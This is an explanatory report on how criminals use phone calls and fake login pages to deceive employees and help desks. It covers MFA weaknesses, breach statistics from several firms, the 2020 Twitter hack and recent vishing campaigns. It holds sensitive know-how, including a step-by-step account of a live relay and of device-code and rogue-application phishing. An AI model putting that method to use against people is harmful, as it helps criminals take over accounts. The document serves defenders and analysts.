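# Social engineering of employees and help desks as a route into companies

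## How companies decide who is logging in

In computer security, social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into granting access or revealing a secret. Criminals use it to gain initial access, the first foothold in a company's systems. Some call employees and pose as the IT department. Others pose as an employee who cannot log in and call the help desk, the in-house or outsourced staff who reset employees' passwords and other login credentials. Both kinds of caller want a working login, and the way a company tells its employees from everyone else explains why a login is worth the effort.

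*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how government systems should identify their users, including employees and contractors. Private companies do not have to follow the guidelines, but the vocabulary and list of threats fit any large employer, so the guidelines are a fair benchmark for what a careful company would do.

### Telling the ways in apart

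An exploit is the use of a software flaw to gain access without permission, and it doesn't require any employee to click, answer or approve anything. In early 2025 at least four groups of attackers probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, that let a stranger upload files to the server without logging in. The case comes from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review in which Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, sorts its investigations by how the attacker got in.

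Phishing needs a victim's help. It uses a deceptive message or page to get someone to give up credentials, such as passwords or codes, or to run something harmful. One group in Mandiant's records emailed a malicious PDF about employee rewards and benefits. Voice phishing, or vishing, is social engineering by telephone or other voice call. Through the first half of 2025, another group used it to persuade employees to give up credentials and to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate cloud application.

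Pretexting means making up a story and a role, usually in live conversation, to get someone to act. It can happen in person as well as by phone. In one NIST example, someone in the same office asks an employee for a password on behalf of the employee's boss.

These terms overlap, which makes attacks hard to count by type. Pretexting refers to the story and voice phishing to the channel, so a single call can be both. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, counts pretexting separately from phishing. Mandiant separates email phishing from attacks in which a live person steers the conversation, reasoning that automated filters are much less effective against a live person. It also has a category for stolen credentials, which typically covers cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid password.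 The password may have come from malware, a leaked database or a criminal forum, and investigators may never learn how it was first exposed. Exploits rank first in both firms' latest counts.

### From the passport to the account

When a company hires Anna, somebody has to check, on or before her first day, that she is who she claims to be. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* breaks this check into steps. Anna hands over documents and personal details. The checker works out which one person they describe, then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. Only after that does the company create her account and register one or more authenticators to it. Authenticators are the things she will log in with, such as a password, a phone app or a security key. NIST calls registering them binding, which in effect records that a particular phone or key goes with her account.

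After that, nobody checks Anna's passport when she logs in. According to NIST's *Glossary*, she instead proves that she possesses and controls an authenticator bound to the account. The company infers from this that she is Anna. That inference is sound only while she alone controls her authenticators and nobody else has bound another one to her account. Most of the attacks in the later cases break one of these two conditions.

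Authenticators use something a person knows (a password), has (a phone or key) or is (a fingerprint or face). Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires at least two of these types. A password plus a PIN does not qualify, because both are things a person knows. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allow fingerprints and faces only together with a physical device, and prohibit voice recognition.

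### What an employee can be talked into handing over

A password is the easiest proof of identity to give away, because an employee can read it out over the phone and whoever learns it can use it until somebody changes it. NIST's list of threats includes a caller who pretends to be a system administrator and gets an employee to reveal a password. NIST calls for at least 15 characters where a password is the only proof, which makes it harder to guess but doesn't make an employee less likely to reveal it.

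One-time codes prevent reuse. When Anna sets up a code app, her phone and the company's login server each store the same secret key. To produce a code, the app runs the key and the current time (or a counter) through a cryptographic function and shortens the result to as few as six digits. The server does the same calculation and compares the results. If the code is based on the time, the time value must change at least every two minutes and the server accepts each code only once, so yesterday's code is useless to a thief.

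A thief who gets the code before it expires can use it to log in. As NIST points out, the six digits aren't tied to the page where Anna types them, so a fake login page can pass them on to the real site. An attack in which the fake page immediately forwards everything the victim types, including the one-time code, is called a live relay. Anna could also give the code to a thief over the phone.

Codes that arrive by text message or automated call work differently. The server makes up a random code and sends it to Anna's phone number, so the code's safety depends on who controls that number. In a SIM swap, the attacker gets an employee of the phone company to move Anna's number to his own SIM card, and he then receives her codes, even though she may have done nothing wrong. Codes sent over the telephone network are the only method that NIST currently labels "restricted", which means an organisation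 that uses them must explicitly accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable.

With push approval, Anna's phone shows a message about a login attempt, and she presses a button to accept it instead of typing a code. This is convenient, but she can press the button without knowing what she is approving. In an MFA fatigue attack, the attacker sends prompt after prompt until the person accepts one, perhaps just to make the phone stop. NIST no longer accepts a bare approval. The employee must also transfer a short secret between the login screen and the phone, for instance by typing a number from the screen into the phone, which requires her to take part in the login herself. This prevents absent-minded approvals but does less against a persuasive caller who stays on the line, and NIST does not count any version of the method as resistant to phishing.

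With a security key or passkey, the device holds a private cryptographic key, and the server knows only the matching public key. At each login the server sends a new random challenge, the device signs it, and the server checks the signature. Anna sees no code to read out, and a fake site can't use the device's answer because it depends on the real site's name. This is called phishing-resistant login, and NIST's definition requires that the protection not rely on the vigilance of the person logging in.

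An employee can still let a stranger onto her computer, and her login method hardly matters if the attacker is already working on her machine. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory about a criminal group of that name, lists among the group's methods posing as IT staff and directing employees to run ordinary commercial remote-access software. The two US agencies and their foreign partners updated the advisory in July 2025.

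### The ticket in the browser

Users wouldn't put up with all this at every click, so after a successful login the server issues a session token, a random secret that Anna's browser keeps, usually in a cookie, and sends with each later request. NIST's *Session Management* treats the token as evidence that a login took place and forbids using it in place of the login itself, except in one narrow case of renewal. In daily use, though, the server accepts the common kind of token from anyone who has it. A person who copies Anna's token can use her session without her password or phone until the session times out or an administrator cancels it.

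Few employees have ever seen a session token, and a caller would struggle to get one read out. Attackers can instead use malware to copy cookies from the browser, and the FBI and CISA name two such programs among Scattered Spider's tools. A live relay doesn't need to steal anything from the employee's machine, because the relay completes the login and the real site issues the token to it. Newer designs make a copied token harder to use by requiring the browser to prove cryptographically that it holds a secret, but NIST still describes these designs as emerging.

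When an employee authorises one cloud application to read data in another, the second application issues the first an access token. NIST warns that such a token can remain valid long after the employee has logged out and left. The callers who talked employees into authorising a doctored application in early 2025 wanted this kind of access. Because these tokens can outlast a login, Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) advises victims to revoke every active session and application authorisation as well as disable the compromised account.

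### Why one login opens many systems

An employee may use email, a chat program, a payroll site, a file store and a customer database in one morning. If each had its own password, a thief who learned one would get into only that system. Most large companies prefer single sign-on, in which a central service called an identity provider logs employees in to many applications at once.

When Anna opens the payroll site, it sends her browser to the identity provider, which checks her password and second factor. The identity provider then issues what NIST calls an assertion, a statement to the payroll site that she logged in, including when and how. The payroll site checks that the assertion is valid and opens its own session without examining her password or phone. When she moves on to the file store, the identity provider can issue another assertion based on the login she has already completed.

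Using an identity provider lets a company require strong login and cut off departing employees in one place. But every application then relies on the identity provider's decisions, including its mistakes. If it accepts an impostor as Anna, the payroll site has no independent way to notice. Logging the impostor out is also complicated, because the sessions at the identity provider and at each application end independently.

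The number of applications and the amount of data that one login opens vary. Okta, which sells identity-provider services, reported in its *Businesses at Work Infographic* (2025) that its customers worldwide had an average of 101 applications each in 2024. The figure covers only Okta's customers, who are presumably keener on cloud software than most companies, and it counts all the applications a company runs, not those any one person can open. Anna's account opens only the applications and data that her job allows. Attackers know that deceiving an administrator exposes more than deceiving a trainee. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider commonly gathers personal details on users with elevated access.

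In January 2026, Mandiant described a series of thefts in which criminals linked to the extortion name ShinyHunters telephoned employees and sent them to fake login pages carrying their own company's branding. The criminals used these pages to collect single sign-on credentials and MFA codes, according to a summary of the findings in The Hacker News (2026). They then enrolled their own devices in the victims' MFA systems, entered cloud applications, and copied data and internal messages to use for extortion. Mandiant stated that the thefts did not involve a security flaw in the vendors' products or infrastructure, which accepted the criminals as legitimate users because they had logged in with valid credentials and codes.

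### The lost phone

If Anna loses her phone but has a second authenticator, such as a spare security key at home, she can log in with the key and register a new phone herself. NIST encourages everyone to keep at least two means of login for this reason. It also requires notifying the account holder through a separate channel whenever a new authenticator is added to the account.

If the phone was all Anna had, she needs account recovery, the process that restores access to someone who has lost a password or second factor. NIST recognises four methods. Anna can use a recovery code that she received when she enrolled and has kept offline, receive a new code at an address already on file, have a code sent to a trusted associate she named in advance, or repeat part of the original identity check. An organisation may add another method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyses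 the risk and documents the choice.

The help desk handles that conversation. The caller cannot use her phone to prove who she is, because she is calling about losing it. She can instead give her employee number, her manager's name, or perhaps a US Social Security number. Mandiant tells help desks to refuse requests backed only by such information, because the ShinyHunters criminals already have it from earlier breaches. But if the caller really is Anna, she cannot work until somebody lets her back in.

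NIST calls the replacement of lost authenticators "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms", partly because call centres are expensive and organisations turn to cheaper, often less secure checks. Social engineering also becomes possible wherever a person helps with the recovery. Recovery lets in people who cannot pass the normal login, so an account is only as safe as the easier of the two routes. A company that issues security keys to all its staff can still lose an account to a caller who claims that her key is broken.

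The required notice to the account holder helps only after the fact, and only if the real Anna reads it. An intruder who is already in her mailbox can delete it, and Mandiant advises companies that use Google's office software to log such deletions.

### The employee and the help desk

The FBI and CISA describe members of Scattered Spider posing as IT staff to get passwords and one-time codes from employees, and sending employees repeated MFA prompts until someone pressed "Accept". The agencies also describe members posing as employees, often over several calls, to get help desks to reset a password and move the account's MFA to a device the group controlled.

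The employee is a weak point because she can approve a login, and no system can detect her reasons for doing so. She may be deceived, tired or taking money. In the last case, NIST says, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". The help desk can let an attacker in without her approval, by replacing the proof on which her login depends. Attackers who get an employee's approval often go on to replace that proof themselves. The approved session will expire, so Scattered Spider's members use the account to register their own MFA devices, which let them log in as the employee without her help.

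## How many break-ins begin with a deceived person

Security writers often describe the deceived employee as the main way into a company, but statistics published in 2026 support this for some sets of cases and not for others. In May, Help Net Security, in *Verizon DBIR* (2026), called exploits the dominant means of initial access in Verizon's worldwide pool of breaches. That summer, Infosecurity Magazine, in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026), said the same of phishing in three months of one response firm's cases.

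Across all victims and systems, exploits are the most common single cause of break-ins. Deception is the most common cause in some settings, especially break-ins to cloud accounts. It is harder to say how far deception trails exploits elsewhere, because the firms that count break-ins define deception differently and often can't tell how a break-in began.

### What Mandiant and Verizon counted

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32% of the firm's 2025 cases. Voice phishing came second at 11%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% a year earlier and 22% in 2022.

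Verizon's dataset is much larger, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, but its top result is almost the same. Exploits were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of the breaches in its chart of entry routes. Stolen credentials had led in every earlier edition of the report, now in its nineteenth year.

| Route in | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Verizon |
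|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | 6% | 31% |
| Voice phishing (Verizon: pretexting) | 11% | 23% | 6% |
| Email phishing (Verizon: all phishing) | 6% | 15% | 16% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 13% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% | left out |
| Break-in at a supplier | 5% | 17% | counted separately |

The rows match only roughly. Verizon leaves insiders and honest mistakes out of its chart, and it records a supplier's involvement alongside the entry route, not as a separate route. Mandiant's list includes categories that Verizon's lacks, such as the 10% of cases in which one criminal group took over access that another had gained.

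The two kinds of phishing add up to 17% in Mandiant's data, and phishing and pretexting add up to 22% in Verizon's. So investigators traced roughly one break-in in five to a message or call that fooled somebody, and nearly one in three to exploits.

Mandiant's insider cases are borderline. Most involved North Korean IT workers who were hired under false or stolen identities. They deceived a recruiter, but then logged in with accounts the company meant to give them. The other cases involved employees or contractors whom criminals had bribed rather than deceived.

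### The bigger percentages

Anyone who has heard that people cause most breaches has probably seen Verizon's "human element" figure, which is 62% this year and covers much more than deception. DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's 2025 edition, when the total was 60%. Credential abuse made up 32%, social actions such as phishing 23%, errors 14%, and people running malware 7%. These categories overlap, since phished passwords are often then abused. The total also includes cases where an employee sends a spreadsheet to the wrong customer or a criminal buys an old password and tries it. Social actions are the closest measure of deception, and their 23% share is close to the sum from this year's chart.

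Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives an even larger number. Unit 42, the company's response team, found that weaknesses in identity played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. That includes intruders' use of stolen logins and tokens, once inside, to gain more privileges and move between systems. An attacker who enters through an unpatched server and then finds an administrator's password would presumably count, even if they never contacted anyone at the company.

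Verizon's narrower figure of the same type is that credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. This is a good reason to protect logins, but it gives little information about how the attackers first got in.

A better argument for the common claim is that somebody may have been tricked into giving up a password months before a criminal used it, so a case of credential abuse may have begun with deception that no investigator saw. Optery, which sells a service that removes personal data from the web, adds all the credential abuse in Verizon's figures to phishing and pretexting and gets 35%, four percentage points more than exploits. On the same figures, deception would equal exploits if about seven in ten of the credential-abuse cases had begun with it.

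Nobody knows whether the breaches that used stolen passwords began with a deceived person, since investigators often can't trace a stolen password to its source. The share of breaches that began with deception could even exceed the 35% that Optery presents as an upper bound. Verizon's four named routes cover only 66% of breaches, and the remaining third may include deceptions that Verizon files under other names.

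Mandiant's figures may also undercount deception. Its "web compromise" category, 8% of cases, includes malicious advertisements and poisoned search results, which may lead a visitor to install a fake browser update. The 10% of cases that began with another group's foothold may have started the same way. If all of these cases and every stolen credential had begun with a deceived person, the total would rise from 17% to 44%, ahead of exploits. That assumption is extreme, because some of the other groups' footholds must have come from exploits.

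The trend is clearer than the total. Descope, a vendor of login software, reads Verizon's chart as showing that exploits began about 6% of break-ins in the 2022 edition and 31% in the 2026 edition, while phishing went from about 17% to 16%. Verizon writes in its public summary that hackers "are shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". The chart does show exploits rising, but phishing's share has barely changed, so attackers don't seem to have given up tricking people.

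### Why the counts differ

A response firm sees only the victims who call it. In 2025 Mandiant worked most often for technology companies (17% of its investigations) and financial firms (14.6%). At Cisco Talos, the security-research arm of the network-equipment maker, public administration and health care each accounted for 24% of cases in early 2026. Verizon also takes in cases from police forces, law firms and insurers. None of the three learns of calls that a suspicious help-desk agent cut short, or of hijacked mailboxes that a company's own IT staff cleaned up.

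IBM's yearly study of breach costs selects its cases differently again, by approaching organisations that have had a breach of moderate size. The latest study covers 602 organisations that each lost between about 2,600 and 115,000 records. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM found phishing by voice or text message in 17% of attacks, and social engineering such as posing as help-desk staff in 13%. If no attack was counted in both categories, the total is 30%, well above what Mandiant's or Verizon's figures suggest for similar methods. The size limits also exclude the very largest thefts, however the thieves got in.

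Mandiant calculates its shares only from investigations in which it could identify the entry point, and the cases this leaves out probably differ from the rest. In Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026), 42% of cases involved inadequate logs or other gaps in what the victim could see, and in several the team could not establish how the attacker had got in. According to Mandiant, intrusions using one stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90. The attackers in those cases favoured network equipment and other devices that security software doesn't monitor, so the missing cases may include many exploits. They may also include deceptions, because a phone call leaves no trace on a company's servers and an embarrassed employee may not mention it. It's hard to say whether exploits or deceptions are undercounted more.

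#### One flaw, many victims

A single software flaw can change the shares within weeks. In Cisco Talos' quarterly figures, attackers used exploits in fewer than 10% of cases in the second quarter of 2025. Flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, a program that companies run to share documents, became public in July, and the share rose to over 60% in the third quarter. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* (2025) attributes most of the jump to attacks on SharePoint. The share was still nearly 40% in the fourth quarter, with phishing in second place, according to Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q4 2025*.

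The order then reversed. In the first quarter of 2026, phishing led with just over a third of the cases whose entry point Talos could determine, ahead of valid accounts at 24% and exploits at 18%. In the second quarter, phishing's share passed one half. A wave of SharePoint cases lowers that share even if the number of phishing cases stays the same, so the drop in July 2025 and the recovery by the new year probably don't reflect changes in how easily employees are fooled.

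The numbers behind these percentages are also small. For the first quarter of 2026, Talos estimates that it saw phishing five times, valid accounts four times and exploits three times. Shares of 24% and 18% would fit a total of about 17 cases, so each case accounts for about six percentage points. The Talos figures are good evidence that phishing can be the most common way in among one firm's clients in a given quarter, but Verizon's thousands of breaches are stronger evidence of how break-ins begin in general.

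A busy group of callers can instead raise the share of break-ins that begin with deception. Part of Mandiant's 11% for voice phishing comes from the early 2025 campaign in which one group talked employees into authorising a doctored cloud application. If that group had chosen another method, voice phishing might well not have ranked second in Mandiant's figures.

#### New labels

Verizon also changed its categories this year and began to list pretexting as a separate entry route, partly because callers had figured in several high-profile ransomware breaches. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% and that the new category explains part of the fall. *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026* (Orlando, 2026) reports that credential abuse would have stood at 16% under the old rules, so relabelling accounts for three of the nine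 points and a change in the cases themselves for the other six. Exploits, at 31%, would have been the most common entry route under either set of rules.

Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against attacks on logins, and he uses the adjusted figure to argue that such attacks are still as common as exploits. Phishing at 16% and credential abuse at 16% add up to 32%, but that total includes attacks on logins that deceived no one, such as those where a machine guessed the password.

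Verizon and Mandiant also classify these attacks differently. Verizon calls it phishing when the attacker sends something and waits for the victim to react, and pretexting when there is a live exchange, such as a phone call. Verizon would count a swindler's week of friendly emails to an accountant as pretexting, but the case doesn't fit clearly into Mandiant's division between email and voice.

Sources disagree most about a newer trick, known in the industry as ClickFix, in which a web page persuades visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers, supposedly to fix a fault or prove that they are human. This is social engineering by any ordinary definition, but Mandiant lists it among the miscellaneous routes, outside both kinds of phishing, and Verizon files it under "baiting". Orlando reports that ClickFix made up 2.7% of the attacks detected in browsers in Verizon's data. He contrasts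 this with findings from Microsoft, which called ClickFix the most common entry point, at 47% of the attacks it observed, and from the security firm CrowdStrike, which saw such lures increase by 563%.

These numbers measure different things. CrowdStrike's is a growth rate, not the share of break-ins that begin with deception, and the attacks Microsoft observed may not have led to breaches. But Orlando's explanation for Verizon's low figure is plausible. An investigator who finds malware on a laptop, but has no record of the web page that came before it, will write down "malware download". If that happens often, the published counts understate deception by an amount that nobody has measured.

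### One phone call, coded four ways

Suppose Anna's employer pays an outside provider to run its help desk. A man calls the provider, gives Anna's name and says he has lost his phone. The agent resets Anna's password and registers the caller's phone as the new second factor. The caller logs in that evening and copies the customer records.

An analyst who hears the recording of the call can easily classify the case as pretexting under Verizon's categories and voice phishing under Mandiant's. But the recording belongs to the provider, which may have deleted it or may be reluctant to hand over proof of its own mistake. The employer's records could show little more than a correct password and an accepted second factor. On that evidence, Mandiant would probably list the case under stolen credentials and Verizon under credential abuse, although nobody stole a password from Anna.

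Because a provider was involved, Verizon would probably also record this as a third-party breach, a group that makes up 48% of all its breaches. TechTarget lists three types of third-party breach. In the one nearest to this case, the attacker first breaks into a supplier connected to the victim's systems and moves on from there. Verizon records third-party involvement separately from pretexting, so one call can count towards both figures.

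Mandiant's chart gives each case a single category, and its definition of third-party compromise requires the attacker to gain a foothold in one organisation and use it against another. A caller who only talks the agent into a reset has no foothold at the provider. If he instead talked her into giving up her login and used her tools to reset Anna's account himself, he would have one, and the case could count as a third-party compromise. If both companies had lost their records before anyone investigated, Mandiant would leave the case out of its percentages.

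### Where deception leads

Deception leads other methods of entry most clearly in cloud break-ins. In Mandiant's 2025 cloud cases, voice phishing was the most common way in at 23%, and email phishing added another 15%, while exploits accounted for 6%. A likely reason is that the cloud provider runs and patches the software, so the customer has few servers of its own to exploit but still controls who may log in. Intruders took data in 59% of the cloud cases, compared with 40% of all Mandiant's investigations.

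The recent Talos figures fit this pattern. Many of the phishing cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved bypassing MFA, including by stealing session tokens, and one long-running campaign targeted Microsoft 365 accounts.

The pattern is quite different for ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, even though phone calls often feature in the famous cases. Mandiant found that 30% of its ransomware cases in 2025 began with access another group had already gained, 27% with exploits, 20% with brute-force password guessing, and 10% each with stolen credentials and web compromise. That leaves 3% for everything else, so voice and email phishing together can hardly have directly started more than that. Some of the access gained earlier by other groups surely came from tricking an employee, but usually through a web page and not over the phone.

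The shares also vary by region and industry. Mandiant put exploits at 28% and voice phishing at 14% in the Americas. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, exploits reached 51% and voice phishing was not in the top three. Verizon found exploits far ahead of phishing in manufacturing, at 38% to 13%, but only slightly ahead in finance, at 22% to 20%. Those industry figures leave out pretexting, and another three points would put deception ahead in finance.

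Both firms' yearly counts stop in 2025, and AI tools that find software flaws may since have raised the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit. That would matter most to companies with many servers of their own to patch. Mandiant's cloud figures, in which break-ins most often began with a phone call, are a better guide for a company that keeps its data in cloud applications behind a single login.

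## Phone calls to employees from a false IT department

Many of the phone calls used in recent cloud break-ins resemble the ones that a 17-year-old and his accomplices made to Twitter employees in July 2020. The caller claims to work in the company's IT department, mentions a believable technical problem and sends the employee to a web page to fix it. Since 2020, callers have changed the excuse and the page, and some no longer need the employee's password.

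### Twitter, July 2020

The fullest public account is a report published that October by the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS). DFS investigated because some of the cryptocurrency companies it regulates lost control of their Twitter accounts in the attack. It estimated that the whole attack took roughly 24 hours. National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Recent Twitter Hack* (2020) quotes the report at length.

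The attackers appear to have looked up employees' job titles and basic duties beforehand so that they could pose more convincingly as colleagues from IT, according to SC Magazine's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*. They also used employees' personal information to win their trust, according to the report quoted by SecureWorld.

On the afternoon of July 14, the attackers phoned several Twitter employees. They claimed to be responding to a problem the employee had reported with the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that remote employees used to reach the company's internal systems. Twitter had recently switched to remote work and VPN trouble was common, so some of them may have been waiting for IT to call back.

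The callers directed employees to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a similar web address. While an employee typed a username and password there, the attackers entered them on the real site, which then sent the employee an MFA notification. Some employees approved it. By DFS's account, the attackers had started a real login, so the notification came from Twitter's own system, although SecurityWeek calls it fake. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to Cooley, in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*.

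The attackers then looked for people with more access. They browsed Twitter's internal websites and learned how to reach other internal applications, IT World Canada reports. On July 15 they targeted employees who could use the internal tools for managing users' accounts, including some in the department that handles court orders and content removal. The New York Times had earlier reported that the attackers also found credentials in Slack, the company's internal chat program. An ordinary employee's login was therefore enough for the attackers to find out whom to target next.

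The attackers started by selling usernames. Early Twitter users had taken names that were a single word, letter or number, and collectors would pay bitcoin for them. Between about 3 and 10 a.m. on July 15, the attackers discussed such sales in online chats. They hijacked several of these accounts and used some of them to tweet screenshots of Twitter's internal tool.

The public noticed at around 3 p.m. Eastern time that day, when a message offering a giveaway of 5,000 bitcoin, with a link for sending money, appeared on the account of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to a timeline by Krebs on Security (2020). Similar messages then appeared on the accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and other celebrities, promising to double whatever people sent.

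The attackers collected just over $118,000 in bitcoin. McGlynn and Bacina report that cryptocurrency companies blocked more than 6,000 further transfers worth about $1.5 million. The attackers therefore received less than a tenth of what people tried to send. National Law Review reports that they took over about 130 accounts, but a CoinDesk story reposted by Cryptonewz (2020) says they targeted 130 accounts and opened the private messages of 36. Fewer than 130 takeovers is more plausible, since attackers who target 130 accounts won't necessarily get into all of them.

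SecurityWeek named three people, aged 17, 19 and 22, who were accused soon afterwards. The 17-year-old and alleged leader, Graham Ivan Clark of Tampa, Florida, pleaded guilty in 2021 and received three years in custody as a youthful offender. In 2023 a federal court in New York sentenced Joseph O'Connor, a British man charged later, to five years for his part in the hack and for other crimes.

DFS called the attackers "unsophisticated cyber crooks" and blamed their success largely on Twitter's weak internal security. Its criticisms included a lack of leadership and a failure to deal with the risks of mass remote working, according to Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020). Twitter described a "significant and concerted effort" to mislead particular employees. Twitter had a reason to present the attack as hard to stop, because that would make the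 company look better. DFS had a reason to stress Twitter's failings, because it was arguing for new regulation of large social media companies, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020) explains. The attackers put work into their research, but nothing in the published account required rare technical skill.

Other companies were soon getting the same calls. In August 2020 Krebs on Security (2020) described callers who offered to help remote workers with VPN trouble and asked for their passwords over the phone or on a copied login page. The callers especially targeted new hires, who presumably had little idea what a normal call from IT sounded like.

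### How a live relay works

The method used on Twitter's employees is a live relay, and most of the later calls to employees still depend on it. Suppose a caller persuades Anna to open a false copy of her company's login page:

1. Anna types her username and password. They go to the attacker.
2. The attacker, or a program he runs, enters them on the company's real login page.
3. The real site accepts the password and requests a second factor. Depending on the company's settings, it texts Anna a code, sends an approval request to her phone or waits for a code from her app.
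4. The false page shows Anna the same request. She was expecting one, so she types the code or presses the button.
5. If she typed a code, the attacker enters it on the real site before it expires.
6. The real site completes the login and sends a session token to the browser that logged in, which is the attacker's.

Anna receives nothing from the real site except perhaps the text message or approval request. Her browser has connected only to the false page, which can show her a success message or an error.

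A one-time code doesn't stop this because everything the real site can check is correct. The password is Anna's, and the code comes from her phone and is only seconds old. A push request has the same weakness. Anna approves it deliberately because she believes she is logging in, and the request does come from a real login to her account.

A security key would stop the relay. With codes and push approvals, only Anna can notice the false address, and she would have to do so while the caller is hurrying her.

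At Twitter, the attackers copied the employee's credentials from the false login page to the real one as the employee typed. Attackers now commonly use software for this, but human operators still take part. Markovic (2026) reports in *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* that in attacks the security firm Arctic Wolf studied that year, an operator controlled the false login page and admitted each victim by hand. The operator presumably coordinates with the caller, and a page that opens only for expected visitors is harder for automated scanners to inspect.

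### A false application on a genuine page

Some callers don't use a false login page. The doctored application in Mandiant's early 2025 cases matches a campaign that Google tracks as UNC6040 ("UNC" marks activity that Google hasn't yet attributed to a known group). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how the callers stole data from Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer records.

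The caller posed as IT support and had the employee open Salesforce's real page for connecting outside applications and enter a code. The code connected an application that the attackers controlled, often a modified version of Salesforce's own program for moving records in bulk. In some cases the attackers had given the application a name that made it look like a support tool.

By approving it, she gave the application permission to read and export data from her company's Salesforce system. The attackers didn't need her password for this step, and there was no false web address for her or her browser to detect. MFA didn't help much because she had logged in properly, on the real site, before authorising the wrong application. Even a security key wouldn't have prevented this, since it protects only the login.

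If Anna's account cannot connect new applications, the attacker gets nothing from Salesforce even if she follows every instruction. Google therefore advised companies to let only a few trusted administrators connect them.

Besides using the application, the attackers asked employees for passwords and MFA codes and sent the employees to a false Okta login page, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The attackers used the stolen logins to take data from other services, including Microsoft 365. The campaign is hard to classify by technique because one call could produce both an authorised application and a stolen login.

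Claims Journal (2025) reports that the victims were companies in Europe and the Americas, and that the callers were particularly successful with English-speaking branches of multinationals. In June 2025 the callers took data from one of Google's Salesforce systems, which held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Google described the stolen data as basic and largely public, and cut off access after what it called a small window of time. At another company, the attackers got only about 10% of the data before someone detected them and revoked their access.

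The demand for money sometimes came months after the call, when the employee might not remember typing a code into a web page for IT. Extortionists calling themselves ShinyHunters contacted employees by phone or email and gave the company 72 hours to pay in bitcoin. Google suspected that the callers had passed the data to a partner who specialised in extortion, which could explain the delay.

### Approving a stranger's device

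Device-code phishing also takes place on a genuine page, but the victim approves a device instead of an application. It abuses a login method made for televisions and other devices where typing a password is awkward. The television displays a short code, and its owner opens the service's website on a phone or laptop, enters the code and logs in. The service then gives the television its own access to the account.

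In the attack, the device waiting for approval belongs to the attacker. Someone claiming to be from IT gives Anna a code, and she enters it on the service's real page. She may also have to log in with her usual second factor. The service then issues tokens to the attacker's device, so the attacker can use her account without knowing her password.

From Anna's side, this looks almost the same as the Salesforce calls. A caller claiming to be from IT gives her a code, and she types it into a page that really belongs to the company named on it. Checking the web address won't help, because the address is genuine. A security key won't protect her either, because she is using it on the right site. She is protected only if she understands what she is approving or her employer has disabled this way of logging in.

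*Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign, tracked by Microsoft since May 2026, in which callers use both device codes and live relays. The callers tell employees to update a passkey, an MFA setting or single sign-on, and then lead them into one of the two attacks. If an employer blocks device-code logins, the same callers can still take over an account through a relay.

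Spies use related tricks. In August 2026 Google attributed campaigns against academics and other people in sensitive fields to three groups that it linked to Russia with high confidence. *Russian-linked hackers turn Google and WhatsApp logins into phishing traps* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the groups abused real Google features for authorising applications and linking devices, and that one group attached its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts. These were personal accounts, which an employer usually can't monitor or protect.

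### Calls to personal phones in 2026

The best-documented calls of 2026 come from a group that Google tracks as UNC6671, which first appeared early in the year. By May it had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK, according to *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026). The group called itself BlackFile when demanding money. It also used the ShinyHunters name at least once, but Google considers the two operations independent.

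UNC6671 hires callers, who often ring employees on their personal mobile phones and say that the company is moving everyone to passkeys or needs an urgent MFA update. Many companies really are introducing passkeys, which would defeat the group's live relay, so an employee may think she is helping to make the company safer. She will also expect some unusual security messages during the supposed change.

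In some recent cases, the caller has faked the company's help-desk number, so the call appears to come from IT. The employee then opens a false login page that looks like the company's own and has the company's name in its address. She enters her password and approves the login or types a code. The attacker receives an active session and immediately registers his own MFA device.

The relay gets past codes and push approvals, and calling a personal phone avoids the security tools on the company's lines and devices. Calling a personal phone also leaves investigators very little evidence. In several cases Microsoft reviewed, the only clue was an employee's memory of a call or text. This supports the suspicion that published counts miss some deceptions.

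Once inside a mailbox, the attackers have deleted security alerts and messages confirming password changes. *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they have also used the mailbox to reset passwords for applications outside the company's single sign-on system. Moving every important application into that system would prevent these resets, but it would also make the first stolen login more valuable.

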